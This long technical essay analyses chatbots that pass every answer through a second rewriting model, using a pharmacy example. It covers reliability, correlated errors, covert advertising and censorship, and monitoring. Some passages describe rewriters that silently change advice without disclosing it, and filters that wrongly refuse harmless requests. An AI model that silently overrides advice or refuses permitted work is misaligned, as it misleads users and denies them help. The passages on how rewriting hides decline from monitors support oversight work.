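The rate of silent overrides also depends on how often the original answers conflict with what the rewriter has learned. Most won't, especially if both models had similar training. In an invented example, if 1% of the pharmacy's answers conflicted and the rewriter silently changed a fifth of those, it would damage 2 answers in 1,000. A test on typical questions could miss a problem that rare. The damaged answers would also tend to be those for people whose circumstances make the general rule wrong.

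### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to report only what the text says and add no judgement. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with 15 models, and it helped most of them. GPT-4o's faithfulness to disagreeable claims rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. The paper lists five models as doing worse, although one of them, an early OLMo-3 checkpoint, scored 94.3% with and without the instruction.

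Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters lost the most faithfulness, falling from 86.7% to 80.1%. Without the instruction, it had often reported a prejudiced claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on this topic fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An operator that wants a faithful rewriter should therefore avoid forbidding it from stating disagreement openly.

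Instructions have had mixed results in related tasks. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two small models were told not to correct misspelled or scrambled text. This reduced the errors such text caused in their transcriptions by roughly 30% to 50%, but the models made slightly more mistakes on clean text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that guidelines for translating social media posts raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from at most 3% of requests to as much as 8%, probably because they told it to preserve profanity, which may have drawn its attention to the offensive content.

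Retraining can address the cause more directly. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of the smaller Tulu-3 with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a disagreeable document. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but they did not test whether retraining had made the model less safe or less capable.

A pattern of internal activity in the larger Gemma-3 also differed between the two versions of a document. Adjusting a related pattern raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 examples, but the benefit collapsed when the adjustment was too strong. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so an operator that rents its rewriter can usually change only the instructions.

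### Disclosed and undisclosed correction

A safety rewriter is supposed to change some of the answers it receives. If an answer encouraged a customer to take a dangerous dose, few people would want the rewriter to pass it on unchanged. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) argues that models should use ethical judgement about harmful material even in routine tasks, and notes that people have been prosecuted for translating extremist content.

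Zahraei and colleagues accept much of this. They consider faithfulness the right aim when someone asks what a document says, but not when someone asks whether to drink bleach. A rewriter in a chatbot falls between these cases, because its task is to pass on an answer, but the user may act on that answer, as the aspirin customer would.

An override is wrong because the reader does not know about it. If the pharmacy's rewriter disagreed with the advice on aspirin, it could keep the original sentence and add, "This differs from the general advice to avoid aspirin in pregnancy. Check with your specialist before you stop taking it." The note would still be overcautious, but the customer would see both the original advice and the general advice, and would know whom to ask.

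*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system that discloses corrections by default. A very small model on the user's device starts an answer immediately, and a larger online model continues it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model begins with "Correction:" and fixes the mistake in one sentence. The paper recommends this style for high-stakes uses and also offers less direct ones, including a joke. The user has already read the mistake, so the system has to deal with it somehow. A rewriter works before the user reads anything, so it can replace a claim without the user seeing that it changed.

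Some rewriters have instructions that prevent disclosure. Campbell and colleagues' training prompt tells the model to return only the corrected message, with no explanation. The model sometimes added one anyway, so the team had it put the correction inside a tag, which makes the correction easy to extract on its own. A program could instead keep the explanation and show users a short version.

Disclosing every changed word would make answers tiring to read, and a note that repeated a dangerous instruction would defeat the purpose of removing it. But if a rewriter removes advice about exceeding a dose, it can disclose the removal without giving the dose. It could fix grammar and tone without comment and add a note only when it changes what the answer claims or advises. This still relies on the rewriter to detect such a change, and when GPT-4o made one, its reasoning often gave no sign of it.

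## A single component that every answer passes through

A rewriter that edits every answer is a single point of failure, meaning it can stop or corrupt the whole service on its own. A pharmacist who misreads a leaflet misinforms only the customers she serves that day, but if an update makes a pharmacy chain's rewriter drop the words "in 24 hours" from its answers, every customer who asks about a dose gets faulty advice until someone notices.

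Sharing one rewriter among several models saves money but exposes them all to its faults. Ji and colleagues, for example, placed the same rewriter after 11 upstream models. An operator might rent upstream models from two companies so that one can take over if the other fails. If both send their answers through one rewriter, the second supplier gives no protection when the rewriter breaks. A gate can let some answers bypass the rewriter, but every answer then depends on the gate.

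### When the rewriter is down

A service with a rewriter needs two models running instead of one. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post about safety filters, points out that the availability of the whole service is the product of the two systems' availabilities. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service works 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime in a 30-day month doubles, from about 43 minutes to 86.

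That calculation assumes that the operator withholds answers while the rewriter is down, which engineers call failing closed. The operator can instead fail open by sending users the unedited answers.

Makers of safety checks disagree about what should happen when a check fails. According to LiteLLM's manual *Vigil Guard*, the software returns an error by default if it cannot reach the checking service. Acteon, which uses a language model to screen automated actions, also blocks by default, because an operator who turns on a safety check presumably expects nothing to go out unchecked. TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway for AI models, suggests ignoring errors from the check for most of the rollout, so that an outage at the checking service does not take the product down. It reserves the strict setting for customers who need strict compliance.

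The right choice depends on what users would see without the check. In tianpan.co's examples, a coding assistant could reasonably fail open for ten minutes if its filter mostly catches passwords and other secrets left in by accident. A chat product with children among its users should not, and neither should a health service whose filter enforces a legal limit. The same reasoning extends to rewriters:

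| Product and rewriter's job | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot, brand tone | Send originals | The facts are the same |
| Pharmacy chatbot, plain language | Send originals with a link to the leaflet | They are harder to read but correct |
| Council chatbot, translation | Send originals and offer a phone number | Some residents cannot read them |
| Chat app for teenagers, removing harmful content | Withhold | One bad answer could do serious harm |
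| Health chatbot, removing individual diagnoses | Withhold | The originals may break the law |

Withholding an answer can do harm too. A customer who has already taken too many tablets needs a reply, so the error message should at least give an emergency number. If the system instead fails open, anyone able to overload a safety rewriter could get unedited answers.

A rewriter can also stop partway through an answer. If it stops after "You can take up to 4 tablets", the operator has to discard the fragment, because the missing words include the time period for that limit and the exception to it.

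### Bad updates

An outage is easy to notice. After a bad update, the rewriter may keep running and returning text, but the text is worse.

Faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 show how a change outside a model can corrupt what users read, although no rewriter was involved. InfoQ (2025), reporting on Anthropic's own account, describes a wrong setting on some servers that caused errors as the models generated tokens. The errors affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

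Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. It announced on September 12, in its incident record *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

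Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to the product around the model, each reaching a different group of users on a different schedule. The model's weights had not changed, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

Automatic checks that a service is running can also miss bad text. In August 2026, a glitch made xAI's chatbot Grok give nonsensical replies while the company said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Users recognised those replies as nonsense, but they would be unlikely to notice if a rewriting layer dropped a condition from an answer.

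Suppose the pharmacy chain displays 100,000 answers a day, nearly all of them sound before rewriting, and an update raises the rewriter's damage rate from 0.1% to 1%. The rewriter would damage about 900 more answers a day, or about 8,100 over nine days, which is how long the wrong setting affected Sonnet 4. Yet 99% of answers would still be fine. The chain could limit the harm by trying the update on 1% of its traffic first. On the first day, the updated rewriter would damage about 10 answers in 1,000 instead of 1, so someone would have to read many of them closely to notice the difference.

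Updates can also make a safety layer too strict. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an August update to Google's Gemini app made it refuse harmless requests, including one about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The evidence is mostly user reports, so it doesn't show how common the refusals were. Users can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice a problem if an overstrict rewriter cuts harmless passages and leaves an answer that looks complete.

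### Delaying an answer or replacing it

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. A rewriter that needs the whole answer can't start until the upstream model finishes, which takes six seconds for a 300-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The operator can make the user wait, or show the original immediately and replace it when the edited version is ready.

Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure service offers a similar choice. By default, it holds text back and releases it in chunks. In its asynchronous mode, users see text immediately, but Microsoft states that the filter can flag harmful text up to about 1,000 characters late. The pharmacy's sentence about the dose is 78 characters long, so a reader could see about a dozen sentences of that length before the filter flagged the first. In 2023, Microsoft cautioned that users might see harmful text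 in this mode and allowed only approved Azure customers to use it. All Azure customers can now switch it on.

Some developers have a reason unrelated to safety for turning on Azure's asynchronous mode. Vercel, a company that makes web development tools, lists slow, chunky text as a common problem with Azure on its help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, and passes on users' suggestion to fix it by turning on this mode.

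Replacing text already on the screen is riskier with a rewriter than with a filter. Users can see when a filter has removed an answer, but a customer who has already looked away will not know that "14 tablets" has changed to "4 tablets". A voice assistant cannot take back a number it has spoken. For doses and other advice that people act on quickly, it is worth delaying the answer until the rewriter has finished. If the rewriter only adjusts tone, it may be better to leave the original on the screen than to change the words while someone is reading them.

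A rewriter that works one sentence at a time, like Lou and colleagues' Stream Aligner, shortens the wait, but it edits each sentence before the next one arrives. If the upstream model writes, "The usual limit is eight tablets. Because of your liver disease, yours is four," a rewriter told to speak directly to the customer might display "You can take up to eight tablets" before the model has written the second sentence.

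### Shared blind spots

A rewriter meant to catch errors is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the upstream model. Suppose the upstream model gets 500 of 10,000 answers wrong. If the rewriter misses 10% of errors, regardless of what they are, 50 wrong answers reach users. If it instead misses half of them because both models tend to make the same mistakes, 250 do. Two components have correlated failures when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

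A rewriter can be good at finding most errors and still perform this badly. Let *p* be the upstream model's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that fall in a shared blind spot, where the rewriter misses everything, and *m* the share of the other errors that the rewriter misses. The share of answers that reach users with an error is

*p*[*h* + (1 − *h*)*m*]

With *p* at 5%, *m* at 10% and *h* at about 44%, the result is 2.5%. Adding a second rewriter with the same blind spots would reduce it only to about 2.25%. Without shared blind spots, adding a second independent rewriter would reduce the result from 0.5% to 0.05%.

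Different language models tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

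Some of this agreement comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for how tempting each option was and still found more agreement than chance among 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.17 for pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar. Choosing a less similar model therefore seems to reduce the agreement, but it does not eliminate it.

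Buying the rewriter from another company does not reliably make it different from the model whose answers it rewrites. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models trained from different starting points agreed on errors 43.9% of the time, while models with a common origin did so 42.0% of the time. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, but the difference was only 2 to 7 percentage points.

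These figures mostly describe cases where both models are wrong. An operator also needs to know how often the rewriter will be wrong when the upstream model is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. At those rates, when one judge is wrong, a given other judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because each judge made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs.

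The errors of these leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open-weight models (0.07 on average). But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a rewriter built on one would wrongly change many correct answers.

Checkers can also miss errors that they don't make themselves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the official answers. It passed 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The researchers attribute this to the better model's mistakes being subtler. On harder problems, two stronger checkers missed only 5% to 9% of another model's errors, but one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong.

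Other studies found more independence between models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against written criteria, and on average only 16% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews of the same work by different models shared 37% to 46% of the problems they found, while repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62%. Models may differ more in how strictly they apply a rule than in the factual claims they accept. If so, a second model would be better at checking whether an answer follows the operator's policy than whether its facts are right.

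Some problems may be beyond every available model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times as many as would be expected from how often pairs of models fail the same problems. The count is small, and a wrong official answer would also make every model appear to fail.

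General tests of a rewriter can hide all this. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its upstream model tends to make. An operator should test the rewriter on real errors from that upstream model. Giving the rewriter the leaflet may help more than switching to a rewriter from another supplier, since the leaflet does not depend on what either model learned in training.

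### Advertising and censorship

Whoever controls the rewriter can change what every user reads. With a product like Kong's, this takes one edit to the administrator's standing instructions. The operator, an employee with access, or an intruder can make that edit. The rewriter also processes text that outsiders can influence, such as web pages quoted in an answer, so outsiders may be able to manipulate its output too.

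Researchers have already published designs for rewriters that insert advertisements. *PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriters with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained to take a user's question, a finished answer and an advertiser's text, and return the answer with the advertisement worked in. The paper reports tests on answers from seven commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewriter needs only the finished answer from these models, so the companies that make them would not have to cooperate. The paper does not describe the rewriter's use in a product.

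A single number, *ρ*, sets how prominent the advertising is. If *μ* is the probability that the trained rewriter gives to the next token, and *μ*<sub>ref</sub> the probability before its advertising training, the system uses

log *μ*<sub>*ρ*</sub> = log *μ* + *ρ* log(*μ* / *μ*<sub>ref</sub>)

At *ρ* = 0, the rewriter behaves as trained. If training doubled a word's probability, setting *ρ* to 2 multiplies it by another four, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In tests, raising *ρ* steadily lowered the relevance and coherence scores, while the advertising effectiveness score rose and then fell. By raising *ρ*, an operator could increase the advertising for all its users without retraining anything.

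Zhang and colleagues report that PILA preserves the quality of answers. It scored 17% to 18% higher than the same commercial models did when prompted to insert the advertisement themselves. This shows that PILA is better than another way of adding advertisements, but not that its answers are as good as answers without any.

One example shows how the advertising can spread into the answer. A user asks about "liver qi stagnation", a concept in traditional Chinese medicine, and the advertisement is for a liver supplement. PILA marks the advertisement with tags, which a product could use to label it. But just before the tags, PILA adds a section comparing Chinese and Western medicine that includes the sentence "It's fascinating how both systems converge on the same insight". That section prepares the reader for the supplement, but a label based on the tags would not cover it, so it would look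 like part of the original answer. The model that scored the results rated this version above one with a more abrupt advertisement.

Other designs limit what the rewriter can change. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) keeps every original sentence in order and inserts prewritten advertisements between them, partly to avoid blending the advertisements with the answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a model rewrites the advertisement to fit the surrounding text but is told not to change the answer. *GEM-Bench* (2025) describes a rewriter that instead adjusts the text around the advertisement, which gives it more freedom to change the answer.

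A rewriter could also be used for censorship, though this risk is inferred from the design and is not a documented case. The pharmacy chain could tell its rewriter to leave out a safety recall of its own-brand tablets. A government could order chatbot operators to remove any mention of a protest. A design like Campbell and colleagues', which lets an operator add a rewriter for another kind of content, would make it just as easy to add one for censorship.

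If a filter blocked questions about a protest, users would see refusals, and many would guess why. A rewriter could instead remove any mention of the protest from the answers. Someone who asks why the main square is closed could read only that it is closed until six and that buses are running on other routes. All of this might be true, and the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

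## When each answer exists in two versions

After a rewriter changes an answer, the operator has two versions and must choose which one to include in the conversation history that the upstream model receives with each new question. A similar problem arises if the operator trains the upstream model on users' ratings, because users rate the rewritten answer rather than the one the model wrote.

### Which version goes into the history

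Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks how many tablets she can take. The original answer is, "Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours unless a doctor has told you to. If you have liver disease, do not take more than two." The rewriter drops the first exception, so she reads, "You can take up to 4 tablets in 24 hours. If you have liver disease, only take up to 2." She then asks whether to take them with food, and the two versions of that answer agree. Her third message is, "My doctor knows about my condition. Does the exception you mentioned apply to me?"

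She means the lower limit for liver disease, which is the only exception she has read. If the history contains the original answers, the upstream model receives two exceptions, and her mention of a doctor suggests the wrong one. The model might reply, "Yes, if your doctor has told you to, you can take more than four." A customer who should take no more than two could then take a dangerous dose.

If the history contains the displayed answers, the model has only the liver exception to discuss, so it is more likely to answer correctly. But it also continues from words it did not write, including the rewriter's mistake. If the customer had instead said that her doctor prescribed six tablets a day, the history would contain a flat limit of four in what looks like the model's own earlier answer, and the model might tell her to cut down. It could avoid giving that advice if the product supplied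 the leaflet again at every turn.

Many questions don't raise this problem. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) distinguishes "self-contained" messages, which a model can answer without its last reply, from "referential" ones, which depend on something only that reply contains. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a model can answer many messages using only what the user has written so far, but explicit follow-ups may need the earlier answer. Users who refer back to an answer can only mean the version they read, so there is good reason to keep the displayed answer in the history. Campbell and colleagues do this in the IBM system, although their tests of longer conversations measured only speed.

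Keeping the original also leaves the upstream model's mistakes in the history. In an example from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, an assistant wrongly concludes that a prepaid balance is zero, and the mistake affects a later reply even after the user has corrected it. If a rewriter corrects such a mistake only in the version the user sees, the upstream model may repeat it in its next reply.

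### How one changed reply affects later ones

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a conversation after someone rewrites a single chatbot reply. A language model played users with conditions such as depression and psychosis, talking to nine chatbots for up to ten turns. A second model scored each chatbot reply from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 810 conversations, scores tended to rise as the conversation went on.

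The researchers then found the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 on the 10-point scale. They continued the conversation from there twice, once with the original reply and once with a calmer rewrite. Across 482 of these branched conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. The difference lasted for all five later turns they examined, with no clear sign of fading, but it was small, at about 0.4 points.

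Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a safety feature that rewrites a reply before the user sees it, but only when a classifier detects early signs of escalation. Their experiment used simulated users, and real people in distress may react differently. Both the simulated user and the chatbot continued from the rewritten reply, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from changing what the user read and how much from changing the chatbot's history. An operator that displayed the rewrite but kept the original in the history might get only part of the benefit.

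*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect on the model by changing its earlier replies while keeping the user's messages fixed. Users in these conversations revealed the requirements of a task, such as writing code, over several turns. Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the effect of a typical reply, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. On average, 57.6% of the replacements made no difference. An operator who tests a few histories and sees no effect could therefore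 still have some conversations where one changed answer matters a great deal.

### Whether models notice

A model might recognise that an earlier reply is not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) using trivial preferences, such as independent or blockbuster video games. In one version, they inserted an earlier reply arguing for the option the model did not normally choose, then asked the model for its final answer.

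In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, said it had written the inserted reply. The researchers also altered its reasoning and the beginning of its current answer. Across the three methods, it detected 9% to 35% of the changes that went against its preferences when asked directly, and it never disowned unaltered text.

Models rarely mention such changes unless asked. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models ordinary conversations in which one earlier reply came from another source. When asked only to continue, the models almost never commented on it, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did at all.

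Writing style mainly affected whether a model identified text as foreign, while disagreement with the content mainly affected whether it returned to its own view. A rewriter that reverses advice could therefore make the chatbot contradict itself. In the aspirin example, a pregnant customer reads advice not to take the aspirin her specialist prescribed. At the next turn, the upstream model might return to its original advice without explaining the change. She could then notice the mistake, but she couldn't tell which answer to trust, and the rewriter might reverse the second one too.

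Larger models also continue their own text with more certainty than other models' text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Llama-3.1-70B was more certain when processing its own replies than when processing four other models' replies to the same 20 prompts. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. The study does not show that continuing another model's text makes answers worse, but an operator that keeps displayed answers in the history should test the upstream model on such histories.

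### Ratings credited to the wrong text

An operator that trains its own upstream model may use user ratings as training data. Suppose the upstream model writes "fourteen tablets", the rewriter corrects this to "4 tablets", and the user gives the answer a thumbs up. If the training system credits that rating to the original answer, the upstream model becomes more likely to write "fourteen" again.

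A good rewriter can remove most of the useful signal from these ratings. Suppose a sound displayed answer earns a rating of 1 and a faulty one earns 0. Sound originals then earn 1 − *f* on average, where *f* is the damage rate, and faulty originals earn *s*, the repair rate. The upstream model's advantage from writing a sound answer is

(1 − *f*) − *s*

Without a rewriter, sound originals have a rating advantage of 1 over faulty ones. With a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 2%, the advantage falls to 0.38. If the repair rate rises to 98%, the advantage is zero, so training on the ratings no longer teaches the upstream model to avoid faults. At 99%, faulty originals get slightly higher ratings on average than sound ones.

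Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have studied the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a safety filter replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one before the agent acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that if training assigns the safe action's reward to the unsafe action the agent chose, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. The filter then has to stay on after training.

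The agent also can't learn how bad its mistakes were, because a filter turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the pharmacy, an answer that allowed 5 tablets and one that allowed 50 might both become "up to 4 tablets" and get the same rating.

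Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to assign the reward. Each has an equivalent for chatbots:

| Method | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Naive | Credit the rating to the original answer |
| Penalty | Credit it to the original, but subtract something if the rewriter intervened |
| Safe action | Credit it to the displayed answer |
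| Both | If the rewriter intervened, train on both the penalised original and the displayed answer |

Assigning the rating to the displayed answer matches it to the text the user saw, but the upstream model then learns from words it did not write, which some training methods handle badly. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty improved performance. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents often did better when the penalty grew with the size of the correction.

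The size of a correction is harder to judge in text. A penalty based on the number of changed characters would discourage rewording medical prose more than changing a single digit that makes a dose wrong.

### Dependence on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a simulated drone came to depend on its filter. The drone had to fly a figure of eight without breaking limits on its position, speed and angle. Its score measured how closely it followed the path, with a maximum of 250:

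| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

When the penalty for corrections was small, the drone flew well with the filter on but could barely follow the path without it. A larger penalty removed this dependence with little loss in the drone's score. Every version still broke the safety limits when the researchers switched the filter off, but larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

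Penalties do not always work. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent learning to play a game based on Snake lost 100 points for each action the filter blocked. Once the filter was off, an agent trained without it still outperformed all those trained with it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing the filter out during training by applying it less and less often, so that the agent experiences the results of its own mistakes. A chatbot operator could do this with simulated users or paid testers, but doing it with customers asking about medicines would be reckless.

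Dependence matters less if the filter is perfect and always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind such a filter need not reduce the agent's final performance. The proof requires a filter that blocks every unsafe action, allows every safe one and never changes. Rewriters miss faults, damage good answers and change with updates, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

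These experiments involved drones, other control tasks and games, so they don't show how strongly a chatbot would come to depend on a rewriter. Such dependence would make it less safe to send users the original answers when the rewriter is down. An operator might have planned to do that because tests showed that the upstream model was good enough alone, but this might no longer be true after training on misassigned ratings. The operator should therefore repeat those tests without the rewriter after each round of training.

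### Retraining the upstream model on corrections

Keeping two versions of an answer can also help improve the upstream model. Ji and colleagues used Aligner to correct an upstream model's answers, then trained that model on the pairs, with each correction marked as better than the original. Unlike a misassigned rating, this labeling correctly identifies the original as the answer at fault. The method works only if the operator keeps both versions.

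The researchers did this for three rounds with a small model, Alpaca2-7B, training a new Aligner for each round. The upstream model became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. Three rounds of ordinary preference training also made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the training data. Ordinary preference data may not resemble the model's current answers, and the resulting errors build up from round to round. Aligner edits the model's own answers, so its corrections stay closer to what the model writes.

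This method assumes that the corrected answer is better, which becomes less reliable as the upstream model improves. Each answer that the rewriter damages would teach the upstream model to prefer a faulty version. In the earlier example, the rewriter repairs 60% of faulty answers and damages 2% of sound ones. At those rates, damaged answers make up about 23% of all those repaired or damaged when 10% of the originals are faulty, but more than 60% when only 2% are. An operator that plans several rounds should have people check a sample of the corrections before each round.

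Retraining can also give the two models the same errors. If the rewriter has wrongly learned that pregnant women should never take aspirin, its corrections could teach the upstream model the same rule. The chatbot would then stop contradicting itself about aspirin, but only because both models would be wrong.

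## What monitoring can and cannot see

An operator can monitor a chatbot by having people check a sample of its answers for faults, or by running an automatic check on all of them. If the chatbot has a rewriting layer, the operator must also decide whether to check the original answers, the displayed answers or both.

### Where to put the monitor

Suppose a monitor recognises any fault it could detect in the text it reads. It would still miss different things in each position:

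| What the rewriter did | Monitor on originals | Monitor on displayed answers | Monitor on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired a fault | Finds a fault that no user read | Finds nothing | Finds the fault and the repair |
| Left a fault in place | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it in both versions |
| Damaged a sound answer | Finds nothing | Finds some of the damage | Finds the damage |

A monitor that checks only the upstream model's original answers can't detect errors the rewriter introduces. If an update made the pharmacy's rewriter drop "in 24 hours" from every answer about doses, the monitor would raise no alarm, because the originals would still be correct.

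An operator that can monitor only one set of answers is better off monitoring the displayed ones, because those are what users read. But the displayed answers don't show which model caused a fault, so engineers could spend days looking for a problem in the wrong one. Some damage is also impossible to detect from the displayed answer alone. "You can take up to 4 tablets" is plausible, and a monitor can detect the missing time limit only by checking the sentence against the leaflet or the original answer.

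A monitor that reads both the original and the rewrite can look for numbers, conditions and warnings that the rewriter changed, but it has to process about twice as much text. The comparison should use narrow questions, since general ones miss a lot of damage. Whichever versions it reads, a monitor will miss an error that appears in both and that it doesn't recognise, such as a false rule about aspirin that both models have learned.

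### How a good rewriter hides decline

Suppose an update to the upstream model raises the share of faulty original answers from 2% to 6%, and the rewriter repairs 90% of faulty answers. A sample of 1,000 displayed answers would contain about 2 faulty answers before the update and 6 after it. A sample of 1,000 original answers would contain about 20 before and 60 after.

The number of faults triples in both samples, but small counts vary a lot by chance. If the operator investigates whenever it finds at least 5 faults in 1,000 displayed answers, it will investigate a healthy upstream model about 5% of the time and miss the decline about 28% of the time. If it checked the original answers instead, it could set the threshold at 30 faults, and would then investigate a healthy model about 2% of the time and almost never miss the decline.

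This example leaves out faults that the rewriter adds. If the rewriter also damaged 2% of sound answers, the displayed sample would contain about 22 faults before the update and 25 after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A decline in the model's answers matters even if the rewriter repairs 90% of the faulty ones. Users still receive three times as many faulty answers as before, which at 100,000 answers a day means 600 instead of 200. The repair rate may also not last, because it is based on the old version's faults and the new version may make different kinds of mistakes. And if the operator plans to send out the original answers whenever the rewriter is down, 6% of them would be faulty, when the operator had planned for 2%.

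### Users and evaluations

Users normally do some of the monitoring by complaining when a chatbot is rude, answers in the wrong language or produces garbled text. These faults are also among the easiest for a rewriter to remove. The faults that remain are more often ones users seldom recognise, such as a wrong dose in a fluent sentence. Complaints may therefore fall more than faulty answers do.

A rewriter can also remove the symptoms of a deeper problem. In 2025, a server fault put odd characters into some of Claude's answers. A plain-language rewriter would probably have deleted those characters, but it might have kept any wrong facts next to them. Users would then have had less reason to complain, and engineers would have had fewer clues to the fault.

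Published evaluations of the upstream model don't fill this gap, because they describe its answers before rewriting. Readers also have to check whether each result describes the model alone or the product with its safeguards. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran many of the safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to check how the model itself behaves. The card notes that its tests of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, measure only one layer of protection. But OpenAI ran the tests of safety for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place.

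If the safeguards only block harmful answers, tests of the model alone probably understate the product's safety. That assumption is unreliable with a rewriter, which can make answers worse as well as better. An operator therefore has to test the model and rewriter together, and repeat the tests when either one changes.

### The edit rate as a signal

An operator can address the masking problem by keeping the original and rewritten versions of each response and counting the rewriter's edits, which are evidence about the upstream model.

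Let *p* be the share of original answers that are faulty, *q* the share of faulty answers that the rewriter edits, and *u* the share of sound answers that it edits. The edit rate is then

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*u*

In the masking example, suppose that *q* is 90%, that each of those edits repairs the fault, and that *u* is 1%. When faults in the originals rise from 2% to 6%, the edit rate rises from about 2.8% to 6.3%. A program can count edits in every answer without anyone deciding which answers were faulty. At 100,000 answers a day, edits would rise from about 2,800 to 6,300, which is far more than chance could explain, so the operator could notice the decline on the first day.

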